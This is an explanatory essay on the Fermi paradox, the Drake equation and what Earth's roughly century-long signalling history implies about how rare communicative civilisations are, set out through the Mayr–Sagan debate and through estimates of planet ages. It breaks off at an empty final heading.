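# The Fermi paradox and the rarity of communicative civilisations: what Earth's short history of signalling can tell us

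## Fermi's question, the Drake equation and Earth's timeline

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation that technological life is common in the Galaxy and the lack of any accepted evidence of it beyond Earth, such as a signal, a probe or a piece of engineering. The Galaxy contains at least 100 billion stars, many of them older than the Sun, and planets commonly accompany stars. Much of the debate concerns communicative civilisations, meaning technological species able to send or receive signals, such as radio, over interstellar distances. The only known example is on Earth, which is about 4.5 billion years old and whose inhabitants have been able to signal across space for roughly a century. Some writers infer from this history that communicative civilisations are rare, or that two of them hardly ever exist at the same time. Others infer the opposite, and still others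 think that one planet's past settles very little.

### From a lunchtime question to a paradox

The physicist Enrico Fermi published nothing on extraterrestrial life. His remark on the subject survives only in other people's memories, which Eric Jones of Los Alamos National Laboratory collected in 1984. Jones recounts in *Where Is Everybody?* that Fermi was walking to lunch at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950 with the physicists Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. They talked about flying saucers and a New Yorker cartoon that blamed little green men for the disappearance of the city's trash cans. Over lunch, Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was. The others laughed, and all understood that he meant extraterrestrials.

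The witnesses disagree about what came next. Teller recalled little more than a remark that the nearest living beings might be very far away. York remembered a series of estimates: the probability of earthlike planets, of life on such planets, of humans given life, and the likely duration of high technology. In York's account, Fermi concluded from these that visitors should have reached Earth "long ago and many times over". Fermi then suggested why they had not: interstellar flight might be impossible, it might never be worth the effort, or technological civilisations might not last long enough. York warned Jones that he was much hazier about these explanations and that Jones should probably discount them.

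*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) credits David Viewing with first spelling out the paradox in Fermi's question, in 1975. Viewing pointed out that everything known about nature suggests humans are not unique, yet there is no sign of anyone else. The astronomer Michael Hart published a stronger version the same year. He argued that a spacefaring civilisation would settle the whole Galaxy within a few million years, a short time compared with the Galaxy's age, so the absence of settlers on Earth means that no such civilisations exist. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument to self-replicating machines, which he thought could explore or colonise the Galaxy in under 300 million years. The phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, in a paper by David Stephenson that cited Hart.

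That last detail comes from Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*. On Gray's reading, Fermi doubted that interstellar travel was feasible, not that extraterrestrials exist, so the argument against their existence belongs to Hart and Tipler. Gray also argues that it is not a paradox, because it assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds they take, and that the colonised state would last for millions or billions of years. If any of these assumptions is false, the contradiction disappears. Gray was also concerned about the argument's practical effect, because Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he cut off funding for NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) in 1981.

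The case against calling it a paradox is stronger than the case against crediting it to Fermi. Gray quotes York's letter only from the point where Fermi explains the lack of visitors. This leaves out the previous sentence, where Fermi concludes that visitors were to be expected, which is most of the paradox. York told Jones to discount the part that Gray does quote. Gray is right, though, that none of the three witnesses remembered Fermi doubting the existence of extraterrestrials.

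In *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, Ćirković (2016) replies that the name is a matter for historians and that the problem survives without it. He prefers a broader version, the "Great Silence", which covers every detectable trace of other civilisations and does not depend on interstellar travel. He adds that, by one calculation, the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is about 6.4 billion years old, almost 2 billion years older than Earth, so the typical civilisation should be older than ours by a similar margin. Inferring the ages of civilisations from those of planets relies on the principle of mediocrity, also called the Copernican principle, which is the assumption that Earth and its inhabitants are typical unless there is evidence to the contrary.

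### Two forms of the Drake equation

York's version of Fermi's estimates resembles a formula that the radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote on a blackboard in November 1961, at a small conference on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Drake, in *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, recalled that he wanted to understand what governs the number of civilisations there are to detect, and that the formula became the meeting's agenda. In its usual form the Drake equation multiplies seven factors together:

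$$N = R \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

- N is the number of communicative civilisations in the Galaxy now.
- R is the rate at which stars form, in stars per year.
- f_p is the fraction of stars with planets.
- n_e is the average number of planets suitable for life around each of those stars.
- f_l is the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises.
- f_i is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence develops.
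- f_c is the fraction of planets with intelligent life that acquire the technology for interstellar communication.
- L is the average length of the signalling phase, the period in which a planet hosts a communicative civilisation.

Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, points out that if N counts civilisations in radio contact with space, L has to be the duration of their radio phase. People often misread it as a civilisation's whole lifespan. A species that used radio for 500 years and then survived for another million years without it would have an L of 500 years.

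All the factors in the formula except L multiply to give a birth rate, the number of new communicative civilisations per year. Multiplying that rate by the average duration L gives the number present at any one time. In the same way, a shop with ten customers an hour, each staying half an hour, has five people in it on average. Prantzos compares this to radioactive decay. If new nuclei appear at a rate P and each lasts for a time L on average, their number N settles where losses (N/L per year) equal gains (P), so N = P × L.

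The second form starts from the stars that exist and asks what share of them has a civilisation at the moment:

$$N = S \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, \frac{L}{T}$$

Here S is the number of stars in the Galaxy and T is the lifetime of a planet, so L/T is the share of a planet's lifetime in which it hosts a communicative civilisation. At any given moment, some planets have not yet reached their signalling phase and others are past it, and L/T is the chance that a planet is in that phase.

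The two forms are the same equation. If stars form at a steady rate R and each stays for a time T, then the number present is S = R × T, by the same reasoning as in the shop. Putting S/T in place of R turns one form into the other:

$$R \times L = \frac{S}{T} \times L = S \times \frac{L}{T}$$

*Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) uses guesses of ten billion suitable stars and a Galaxy ten billion years old, which means one suitable star formed per year on average, and sets the middle factors at 1, 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1. The rate form then gives N = 1 × 0.01 × L = L/100, and the share form gives the same result, ten billion × 0.01 × L/(ten billion) = L/100. The Galaxy would therefore have one signalling civilisation if the signalling phase lasts 100 years and a million if it lasts 100 million years. Freitas also describes an early version of the equation that leaves out time. It treats every civilisation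 as permanent, so the same guesses give 100 million.

Many stars have lifetimes longer than the age of the Galaxy, so none of them has died yet, and for these stars T has to be the time over which they have been accumulating. *Searching for a standard Drake equation* (2019) sets the number of stars equal to the formation rate multiplied by the age of the oldest ones. For stars like the Sun, which shine for about ten billion years, the choice of T makes little difference.

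The equivalence also requires fairly steady star formation, and the Milky Way's rate has varied. Astronomy Notes' *Drake Equation* divides 200 billion stars by ten billion years to get an average of 20 a year, compared with about 2 a year now. Prantzos puts the present rate at about 4 stars a year and the long-run average at about 10, and considers the Milky Way steady enough for the formula to hold approximately. The formula would fail in an elliptical galaxy, where nearly all the stars formed in the first couple of billion years. For the Milky Way the error is a factor of a few, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the biological factors, none of which has been measured.

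N is an average. *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (2021) treats the births and deaths of civilisations as random events, so the actual number fluctuates around N. If N were one, the Galaxy would have no civilisations about 37 per cent of the time. N can also be below one, which Prantzos explains as meaning that the gap between one civilisation and the next is longer than a civilisation lasts.

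N also includes only the civilisations that exist now, which can be a tiny fraction of all that have ever existed. Crawford considers a deliberately optimistic case in which one new civilisation appears every year and lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would exist today, or one for every hundred million stars. But about ten billion would have existed over the Galaxy's history, enough for one star in ten to have hosted one. "Rare" can therefore mean that civilisations seldom arise, or that they arise often but seldom exist at the same time, and the two claims need different evidence.

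### Earth's timeline

Earth is the only planet for which anyone can fill in the dates.

| Event | Date | Share of Earth's history already past |
|---|---|---|
| Earth forms | 4.5 billion years ago | 0% |
| First life | about 3.8 billion years ago | 16% |
| First complex cells, with a nucleus | about 1.8 billion years ago | 60% |
| First land animals | roughly 430 million years ago | 90% |
| Genus *Homo* | about 2.8 million years ago | 99.94% |
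| First radio transmissions | 1890s | more than 99.99999% |
| Strong transmitters in wide use | 1940s | more than 99.99999% |
| First deliberate search for alien signals | 1960 | more than 99.99999% |

The dates for first life and complex cells are those the biologist Ernst Mayr used in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996) to argue that high intelligence is improbable. Both dates are uncertain. The oldest widely accepted microbial fossils are about 3.5 billion years old, and researchers dispute the older chemical traces. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), Spahn and Teufl assume that life appeared only 500 million years after Earth formed, or 4 billion years ago. A shift of that size affects estimates of how easily life begins, but not the length of the signalling phase.

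The last three rows are close together on a geological scale, but they bear on when the signalling phase began. Guglielmo Marconi sent radio messages in the 1890s and claimed a transatlantic signal in 1901. Little energy from these early transmissions escaped into space, because the upper atmosphere largely reflects their long wavelengths back to the ground. Powerful transmitters at shorter wavelengths, for radar and television, spread from the 1940s. Astronomers detected radio waves from the Milky Way in the early 1930s, but nobody listened for other civilisations until 1960, when Drake spent several months pointing a 26-metre dish in West Virginia at two nearby Sun-like stars and heard nothing.

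Spahn and Teufl require a civilisation to be both detectable and able to detect others. They date Earth's nearly omnidirectional transmissions to about the 1940s and its nearly continuous listening to the large radio telescope arrays of the 1960s, so they estimate that Earth has met both conditions for about 65 years. This figure is generous in one respect, because by their estimate Earth's stray radio noise is detectable for a few light years at best, about the distance to the nearest star. A deliberate, narrow beam could carry much further, perhaps thousands of light years, but only in the direction it is aimed.

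### The signalling fraction

Dividing the signalling phase by the age of the planet gives the signalling fraction. For 65 years,

$$\frac{65}{4{,}500{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about 1.4 in 100 million. For 100 years, a rounder figure between the dates of the first radio messages and the first strong transmitters, it is about 2.2 in 100 million. Counting from Marconi would raise it to about 2.9. If Earth's history filled a single day, the 100 years would occupy the last two thousandths of a second.

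Someone who looked at Earth at a random moment since its formation would have had about a 2 in 100 million chance of finding a communicative civilisation. This fraction is not yet a value for L/T, because the signalling phase has not ended. If people go on signalling for a million years and Earth stays habitable for about another billion, the final fraction would be nearly 2 in 10,000, some ten thousand times larger than today's.

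The fraction becomes a base rate when we use it to estimate anything about other planets. A base rate is how often something happens in a set of cases, used as a first estimate for a new case. The estimate depends heavily on which set, or reference class, we choose. Among the years of Earth's history, the rate is about 2 in 100 million. Among human civilisations it is at most one in twenty, since Mayr counts at least twenty in the last 10,000 years, only one of which learned to signal into space. Among planets on which biologists have found life, it is one in one.

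Applying Earth's signalling fraction to other planets also requires assumptions about how those planets develop. Prantzos's figures, which he regards as optimistic, imply that about 0.1 habitable planets form in the Galaxy each year, or a billion over ten billion years. If every one repeated Earth's history on Earth's schedule and then signalled for exactly 100 years, about ten would be signalling now. Multiplying the billion by Earth's fraction gives 22 instead, because the fraction is calculated over 4.5 billion years, while the planets formed over ten billion. This discrepancy is minor compared with the assumption that every habitable planet repeats Earth's history, for which the signalling fraction provides no evidence.

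Earth is also a biased sample, because only places that have produced observers can be observed from within. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Anyone who calculates a signalling fraction for their own planet must live on one where the fraction is above zero.

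## The case that Earth's record shows communicative civilisations to be rare

The classic argument for rarity comes from evolutionary biologists. In 1995 one of them, Ernst Mayr, debated the astronomer Carl Sagan in the newsletter *Bioastronomy News* about whether a search for extraterrestrial signals had any real chance of success. They agreed that planets are plentiful and that life has probably begun on many of them, but disagreed about what usually follows. Mayr used Earth's record as his evidence.

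This record contains three counts:

- **Time:** about 100 years of signalling in 4.5 billion, or 2.2 parts in 100 million.
- **Species:** one technological species in perhaps 50 billion.
- **Civilisations:** one with radio out of at least 20 that humans have founded.

The three counts estimate different things, though people often treat them as adding weight to the same conclusion. The time count, the only one directly about planets, estimates how likely a planet like Earth is to be signalling at a random moment. The species count estimates how likely any given species is to become technological, and the civilisation count estimates how likely any given society is to invent radio.

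### Mayr's eight conditions

Mayr listed eight conditions that must all hold if a search is to succeed, and gave a verdict on each.

| | Condition | Mayr's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life can begin repeatedly beyond Earth | Probable |
| 2 | Other habitable, Earth-like planets exist | Probable |
| 3 | Conditions on the planet allow intelligent life to develop | Improbable |
| 4 | Life there evolves towards high intelligence | Highly improbable |
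| 5 | Some species becomes intelligent enough to found a civilisation | Improbable |
| 6 | The civilisation can send and receive signals | Improbable |
| 7 | Its members have sense organs suited to electronic signals | Improbable |
| 8 | It lasts a long time and keeps signalling | Improbable |

The reasons for these verdicts vary in quality. On condition 3, Mayr noted that a single spell of too much heat or cold during the past 3.8 billion years would have prevented intelligence from appearing. The verdict on condition 6 relies on the civilisation count, and the verdict on condition 8 on his view that all civilisations are short-lived. The argument on condition 7 is the weakest. Mayr pointed out that many animals depend on smell and that plants and fungi cannot receive electronic signals, but humans have no organ for radio waves either and built receivers to detect them.

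Sagan remarked that Mayr was in effect working through the Drake equation in words instead of numbers. Conditions 1 and 2 correspond to f_l and n_e, conditions 3 to 5 to f_i, conditions 6 and 7 to f_c, and condition 8 to L. Mayr multiplied the six improbable conditions together and arrived at "an improbability of astronomic dimensions".

Whether that follows depends on how improbable each of the six conditions is, and he gave no numbers. If each had a chance of one in ten, the product would be one in a million, and in a Galaxy with 10 billion Earth-like planets about 10,000 would still meet all six. If each had a chance of one in 100, the product would be one in a trillion, and there would probably be nobody to find. At about one in 46 for each condition, one planet would be expected to meet them all.

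Mayr's conclusion was also narrower than people often take it to be. In his last reply to Sagan, he said he was discussing the chance of establishing the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence with the means available, which he considered virtually zero, and not whether such intelligence exists. One could consistently accept that and still believe in thousands of civilisations.

### A century in 4.5 billion years

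Mayr told a fable to explain condition 8. Intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy discover Earth a billion years ago and think it might one day produce intelligence. They send signals to it for a billion years and never get an answer. In 1800 they decide to try for only 100 more years, and when they have still heard nothing by 1900, they conclude that Earth has no intelligent life. Mayr concluded that even thousands of civilisations would have very little chance of making contact, because each has only a short "open window" for it.

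The fable leaves out the time that signals take to travel. If the beings lived 1,000 light years away, the signals they sent in 1900 would not arrive until 2900, and radio astronomers could be hearing their earlier ones today. Since nobody on Earth listened before 1960, we would have missed all their signals only if they lived within about 60 light years. We could still hear beings further away, but they would stop waiting before any answer could reach them.

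The general point about overlap survives this correction. Suppose that two planets have signalling phases of A and B years, which fall at random within a span of T years. The chance that the phases overlap is then roughly

$$\frac{A + B}{T}$$

Two signalling phases of 100 years each in 4.5 billion years have about a one in 22 million chance of overlapping. Travel time shifts one phase relative to the other, but this doesn't change the odds if the phases fall at random. Mayr's beings, who signal for a billion years but miss Earth's century, have a better than one in five chance of overlapping with it. His pessimism comes from his belief that no civilisation lasts nearly that long, so both windows are short.

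One in 22 million is a tiny chance for any one planet, but the Galaxy may have billions of planets. If Earth is typical, the number signalling now is the number of Earth-like planets multiplied by Earth's signalling fraction:

$$10{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 2.2 \times 10^{-8} \approx 220$$

$$300{,}000{,}000 \times 2.2 \times 10^{-8} \approx 7$$

The planet numbers differ so much because astronomers disagree on what to count. Wandel (2016), in *How far are Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence after Kepler?*, estimates that the Galaxy has one to ten billion planets with life. He assumes that life starts on at least a tenth of suitable planets, and he counts as suitable the planets of red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that make up about three quarters of all stars. If we count only Sun-like stars and assume that 2 to 4 per cent of them have an Earth-sized planet at the right distance for liquid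 water, his figures imply 200 to 400 million such planets among 100 billion stars.

Published estimates of that percentage for Sun-like stars range from under 1 per cent to 50 per cent or more, according to *Modelling the Milky Way's exoplanet population based on cosmological galaxy simulations* (2025). Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, trace much of the spread to the very small number of such planets that the Kepler space telescope detected, which forces researchers to extrapolate from larger planets. The estimates also depend on the definition of "Earth-size". In one study, lowering the minimum from 0.75 to 0.5 of Earth's radius more than doubled the estimate.

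The Galaxy's disc is about 100,000 light years across and only about 1,000 thick, so Wandel treats it as flat when civilisations are widely spaced. Its area is about 7.9 billion square light years. If the Galaxy held 220 civilisations, each would have about 36 million square light years, equal to a square 6,000 light years on a side. If they were scattered at random, the nearest neighbour would be closer than this, at about 3,000 light years on average. With seven civilisations, each square would be about 34,000 light years on a side.

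Civilisations that signal for only a century cannot exchange messages over such distances. A message that takes 6,000 years to arrive would reach its recipients about 5,900 years after its senders fell silent. To exchange a question and answer within 100 years, two civilisations must be within 50 light years of each other. If the 220 civilisations are spread evenly through the disc, the chance that one of them is that close to Earth is about one in 70,000.

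If civilisations arise at a steady rate, the number whose signals are passing Earth now is about the same as the number signalling now, although nearly all the senders of the passing signals would have fallen silent long ago. Whether a telescope could detect any of these signals depends on how powerful they were and where the senders aimed them.

Westby and Conselice (2020), in *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Intelligent Life*, made a similar estimate with more detailed astronomy. In their strictest case, a civilisation signals for 100 years on every suitable planet whose star is between 4.5 and 5.5 billion years old and has at least the Sun's share of heavy elements. Their inputs imply about 355 million such planets. If each civilisation's 100 years fell at random within that one-billion-year window, 36 would be signalling now, with a range of 4 to about 210, and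 the nearest would be at most 17,000 light years away.

That number of planets is close to the lower figure used above. They get 36 civilisations, compared with 7 from the simpler sum, mainly because they divide the century by one billion years instead of 4.5 billion. When they let civilisations arise at any time after a star is 5 billion years old, the same 100-year phase gives about 480 to 930, depending on how many heavy elements a star needs. Either window is reasonable, so the answer is uncertain by a factor of ten or more even before considering biology.

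Westby and Conselice describe their estimate of 36 civilisations as a minimum, because civilisations may last longer than a century. It is a minimum only with respect to lifespan, because they also assume that every suitable planet produces life, intelligence and radio. They acknowledge that this assumption makes their results upper limits on the number of planets where intelligence forms.

Apart from the number of planets, the estimates of 220 and 7 depend on three assumptions:

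- **Earth is typical.** Every Earth-like planet produces a signalling species, and does so about as late as Earth did. If only one in 1,000 ever does, 220 falls to 0.2.
- **Signalling phases fall at random.** Planets formed at very different times, which makes this plausible, but anything that held life back across the whole Galaxy until recently would bunch the phases together and produce more overlap.
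- **Signalling ends after about 100 years.** The result rises in proportion to the length of the phase, so phases of 10,000 years would give 22,000 civilisations. Earth's own phase has not ended.

The time count alone therefore gives a sparse Galaxy, with about seven civilisations even at the lower planet number. For us to be alone in the Galaxy, the great majority of Earth-like planets would have to never produce a signalling species. We cannot infer this from Earth's timeline, because the calculation assumes that all of them produce one.

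### One civilisation in 20, one species in 50 billion

Mayr uses his other two counts to argue that Earth is not typical. The count of civilisations is the weaker of the two. If each civilisation had an independent one-in-20 chance of inventing radio, a species that founded 20 of them would have a 64 per cent chance of inventing it at least once. Radio would therefore be more likely than not on a planet like ours.

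Nor were the 20 independent. Mayr's list runs from the Indus Valley and Sumer through Egypt and Greece to "the whole series of European civilizations", which borrowed heavily from their predecessors. The total is also a matter of judgement, and the anthropologist Irven DeVore puts it at about 25 in Counterbalance's *Could E.T. Call Home?*

Mayr based his species count on the assumptions that 30 million species are alive today and that a species lasts about 100,000 years on average. He concluded that billions of species, perhaps as many as 50 billion, have existed since life began. He called the number speculative, and it does not follow directly from his assumptions. If there had always been 30 million species, each lasting 100,000 years, the total over 3.8 billion years would be about 1.1 trillion. A total of 50 billion implies an average of about 1.3 million species alive at any one time.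 That lower average may be more realistic, since there were only microbes for much of that period, but Mayr did not explain how he got from his assumptions to his total.

The exact number of species cancels out. If each species has a one-in-50-billion chance of becoming technological, a planet with 50 billion species should produce one on average, and has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. With a trillion species, the chance for each is 20 times smaller, but there are 20 times as many of them. Used as a base rate in this way, the species count again makes Earth look ordinary. This calculation also depends on other Earth-like planets having as many species as Earth, which Mayr said nobody knows.

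Mayr's case for rarity therefore needs a different inference, which he supplied. When a trait helps organisms to survive, evolution tends to produce it repeatedly. Vakoch (2013), in *Life Beyond Earth and the Evolutionary Synthesis*, reports that in 1985 Mayr estimated that eyes had evolved independently at least 40 times. High intelligence evolved once, and Mayr could think of only two explanations. Either natural selection does not favour high intelligence, since millions of species manage well without it, or it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire.

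Mayr mostly argued that high intelligence is difficult to evolve. Brains use a great deal of energy, and only birds and mammals, which are warm-blooded, show even some intelligence. Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 5 million years ago, but the large brain appeared less than 300,000 years ago. Mayr cited a suggestion that it could not evolve until mothers no longer lived in trees and had their arms free to carry babies, who are helpless while their brains finish growing.

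He also traced intelligence through the evolutionary tree. Bacteria and their relatives had the planet to themselves for about 2 billion years, in perhaps 50 to 100 lineages, and none became intelligent. Of 60 to 80 major groups of animals, only the chordates produced high intelligence. Among the chordates, only the vertebrates did, among the vertebrates only the mammals, and among about 24 orders of mammals only one. Because every living species is at the end of a similarly long series of branches, the evidence that intelligence was hard to reach is that the other branches did not reach it, rather than the length of the path.

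A single origin of technological intelligence is strong evidence that the average number of origins per planet is not high, but only weak evidence that it is very low. Suppose such intelligence arises at random. If the average were 40, as with eyes, a planet with exactly one origin would be almost impossible to find. If the average were one, about 58 per cent of the planets with any technological species would have had exactly one origin. If it were one in a million, nearly all of them would.

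Earth's record therefore counts strongly against the idea that technology arises as readily as eyes do. It barely helps us tell whether technology had an even chance of arising here or a one-in-a-million chance, because people living on either kind of planet would usually find that it had arisen once. Even the evidence against a high average number of origins per planet is weaker if the first technological species prevents others from appearing, as humans may well do.

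To argue that the chance is tiny, biologists need to explain why evolution would seldom take that route. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who helped combine Darwin's natural selection with genetics in the 1930s and 1940s, offered an explanation in 1964 in "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids". Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, notes that Simpson thought biologists were better placed than physicists to judge the question. Mayr later complained that almost all the supporters of the search were astronomers, physicists and engineers.

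Simpson, like Mayr, multiplied probabilities. He rated the chance that suitable planets exist as fair, and the chance that life arises on them as much lower but appreciable. He thought it exceedingly unlikely that such life would evolve in a predictable way, and the chance that this would lead to humanoids almost negligible. He was pessimistic even though, as Conway Morris (2003) points out in *The non-prevalence of humanoids?*, he accepted that so large a universe must have a considerable number of planets with life.

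He based the two small probabilities on his view of evolution as history. The fossil record, he wrote, shows "no central line" leading steadily from single-celled organisms to humans. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes in reproduction produce variety, and selection keeps whatever suits current conditions, which asteroid impacts, ice ages and competing species keep changing. Each species depends on the whole sequence of earlier events, so if any stage had gone differently, today's species would be different and *Homo sapiens* would not exist.

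The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky made the same point with a thought experiment, which Vakoch also describes. He imagined another Earth that already had every species alive in the Eocene, some 34 to 56 million years ago. For humans to evolve there, the same mutations would have to occur again, and the same selection would have to act on the roughly 50,000 genes that he supposed had changed since. Dobzhansky considered the chance practically zero, even though life on this planet would already match the result of about 99 per cent of Earth's history.

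That is convincing about humans. But Simpson defined a humanoid much more broadly, as any organism intelligent enough to communicate rationally with us, whatever its anatomy. Even if evolution would never produce *Homo sapiens* twice, it might still produce something else that builds radio telescopes. Simpson conceded that nobody could answer this objection categorically. He replied that the causes of human intelligence were so special, and had operated for so long, that a comparable mind was extremely unlikely anywhere within reach. He added that if our exact history had made humans inevitable, they would be even less likely anywhere with a different history. He called the search for humanoids "a gamble at the most adverse odds with history" (quoted on daviddarling.info).

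The reply does not solve the problem. The more closely the human outcome depended on Earth's exact history, the less we can learn from that history about outcomes elsewhere, including how many other routes lead to a species with radio. Sagan relied partly on those other routes in his answer to Mayr.

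## The case that the same record shows them to be common

Sagan agreed with the biologists that evolution has no foresight, but he thought a search for signals needed only "the functional equivalent of humans". Such creatures might live in the sea or the air and have an unfamiliar chemistry. Even if each route to them is very unlikely, evolution may have a substantial chance of taking at least one. For example, a million independent routes, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Nobody knows how many routes there are, so this argument answers the objection that any particular route is unlikely, but it doesn't show that technology is likely.

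Sagan's other reply started from the same evidence as Mayr's case, Earth's own record, and reached the opposite conclusion.

### One success in one trial

In his debate with Sagan, Mayr argued that technological species are rare because only one of Earth's 50 billion species became technological. Sagan counted planets instead. The only planet whose history we know did produce a technological species, and the Sun still had about 5 billion years left to shine. If we can extrapolate from this one case, Sagan argued, other Earth-like planets also have enormous numbers of species, and at least one of those species becomes technological well within the lifetime of its star. He wrote that Mayr "cannot have it both ways", since ruling out extrapolation would also rule out the one-in-50-billion figure, which comes from the same planet.

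Mayr answered that nobody has evidence of enormous numbers of species on other planets. Sagan replied that he had inferred those species from the same data that led Mayr to rule out other technical civilisations.

Sagan is right about the species count. Used as a base rate, it predicts about one technological species on a planet like Earth. But his reply does not affect Mayr's other reasons for thinking that high intelligence is hard to evolve, such as the energy brains use, because they do not depend on a count.

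One argument that technological civilisations are common treats Earth as a single trial that succeeded. By the usual statistical standard, one success in one trial would let us reject any chance below 5 per cent that an Earth-like planet produces technology, and 5 per cent of 300 million such planets is 15 million. This argument ignores the observation selection effect, and people disagree about how much evidence is left after allowing for it. Technology on Earth also arose with less time to spare than Sagan suggested, because the planet will probably become too hot for life long before the Sun dies.

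Sagan argued in 1974 that life must begin easily, because it appeared on Earth soon after the heavy asteroid bombardment ended, about 4 billion years ago. But he called this "at best a plausibility argument", and he saw that it did not apply to technology, which took almost 4 billion more years to appear.

He also reinterpreted Mayr's count of civilisations. The civilisation that built radio telescopes was also at the forefront of weapons technology. The Aztecs had a better calendar than the Europeans who destroyed them, and if they had survived, they might have built radio telescopes some centuries or millennia later. The fact that only one civilisation built radio telescopes therefore does not show that the others were incapable of doing so.

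### Two curves

Sagan then used two imaginary curves to consider when technology would appear on other planets. The arrival curve gives the chance that a planet has produced a technological species by a given age. Sagan assumed it starts very low, becomes noticeable after a few billion years, reaches about 50 per cent at 5 billion years (roughly Earth's age), and perhaps approaches 100 per cent at 10 billion. The age curve gives the number of Sun-like stars of each age, from newborn to about 10 billion years old. Multiplying the two at each age gives the number of planets of that age that have produced technology.

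Suppose there are 100 planets aged 3 billion years, 100 aged 5 billion and 100 aged 10 billion, and that technological species have arisen on 10, 50 and 100 of them respectively. Of these 160 species, 100 arose on the oldest planets, and nearly all would have appeared millions or billions of years before ours. Sagan concluded that if we ever hear from anyone, it will most likely be a civilisation considerably more advanced than our own.

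The conclusion also depends on how long civilisations last, because the length of their signalling phase limits how far ahead of us they can be, however old their planets are. Suppose that technology always appears when a planet is 5 billion years old, and that planets' ages are spread evenly up to 10 billion years. If civilisations never ended, their ages would be spread evenly from zero to 5 billion years, and only about 2 in 100 million would be younger than ours, which has had radio for about a century. If each signalled for exactly 1,000 years, 90 per cent of those signalling now would be older than ours, but by 900 years at most. If each signalled for 100 years, none would be older.

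Mayr dismissed the curves as "physicalist thinking". He said they were linear and strictly deterministic, which suits physical phenomena but not evolution or the origin of civilisations. This is partly unfair, since the arrival curve is a probability and Sagan said that some planets would doubtless never produce technology. But Mayr was right to distrust the height of the curve, because the 50 per cent comes from a single planet. If the true chance were a million times lower at every age, the typical age of civilisations would be the same, but there would be a millionth as many. The curves are therefore better evidence that other civilisations are old than that they are common.

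Sagan and Mayr also disagreed about whether evolution favours intelligence. Sagan held that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", other things being equal, and saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Mayr replied that if this were so, bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart, but they had not. Sagan pointed out that bacteria and other single-celled organisms are our ancestors, so some of their descendants did become smart. Both are right about the facts. The highest level of intelligence among animals has risen over time, while most lineages have stayed as they were. That pattern does not show how often the leading lineage would go on to invent radio.

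Sagan argued separately that intelligent species would acquire radio. He put the chance that an impact will destroy civilisation in the next century at about one in 2,000. At that rate, a civilisation without defences would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a million years. Any that lasts so long must have learned to track and deflect asteroids, which requires radio technology. Mayr called this unrealistic and asked how the survivors of earlier impacts could be selected to develop electronics. His objection is a good one, because impacts remove civilisations without radio but do not lead the others to develop it. Sagan's argument implies that most very old civilisations can signal, but does not show how many there are.

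### The head start

Crawford argues that technology need not be rare on planets with life, even though it took most of Earth's history to appear here. The average rocky planet in the Galaxy is about 7 billion years old, so if technology usually takes as long as it did on Earth, the average planet reached that stage about 2.5 billion years ago.

Crawford takes the figure from two studies. Lineweaver's *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* combined the history of star formation with the gradual build-up of elements heavier than helium. Stars with too few of these elements lack the material for rocky planets, while those with too many tend to have giant planets that move inwards and destroy the smaller ones. Lineweaver found that Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars are on average 1.8 billion years older than Earth, give or take 0.9 billion, and that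 about 74 per cent of them are older than Earth. *Terrestrial Planets Across Space and Time* (Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues, 2016) used simulations of galaxy formation and found that planets of Sun-like stars are on average 2.8 billion years older than Earth, and those of red dwarfs 3.9 billion years older.

Both studies describe the universe as a whole, and Zackrisson and colleagues find that the largest galaxies have the oldest planets, so the Milky Way's figure could differ. It still seems safe to say that the Milky Way's planets are older than Earth on average, since Westby and Conselice put the average age of its stars at 9.8 billion years. *KOI-3158* (2015) describes a star about 11.2 billion years old with planets of roughly Earth's size, which were already older when Earth formed than Earth is now. They orbit too close to their star to be habitable, but they show that rocky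 planets formed early.

The signalling fraction is calculated entirely from Earth's first 4.5 billion years, so it contains no information about what happens later. If a planet acquired technology at 4.5 billion years and kept it, then by the age of 7 billion years it would have been signalling for 36 per cent of its history, compared with 2 parts in 100 million for Earth. A base rate taken from Earth's past would then greatly undercount civilisations on older planets.

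But if the signalling phase lasts only 100 years, the fraction for the older planet is 1.4 in 100 million, slightly lower than Earth's. Extra time raises the fraction only if signalling phases are long or recur. Crawford suggests that a planet like Earth could in principle support dozens of separate transitions from biology to technology over a billion years or more. Thirty phases of 100 years each would raise the fraction at 7 billion years to 43 in 100 million, much higher than Earth's but still tiny.

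The head start has a much larger effect on the number of civilisations that have ever existed, because most planets have already had as long as Earth took to produce one. However, Crawford thinks that if civilisations had been common, some would have left evidence of a visit, so he infers that at least one of the biological steps is very improbable.

The head start also does not apply to distant galaxies, because we see them as they were when their light set out. In Zackrisson and colleagues' model, the rocky planets in the observable universe are on average only 1.7 billion years old as we see them, almost 3 billion years younger than Earth.

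### Earth's schedule applied to the Galaxy

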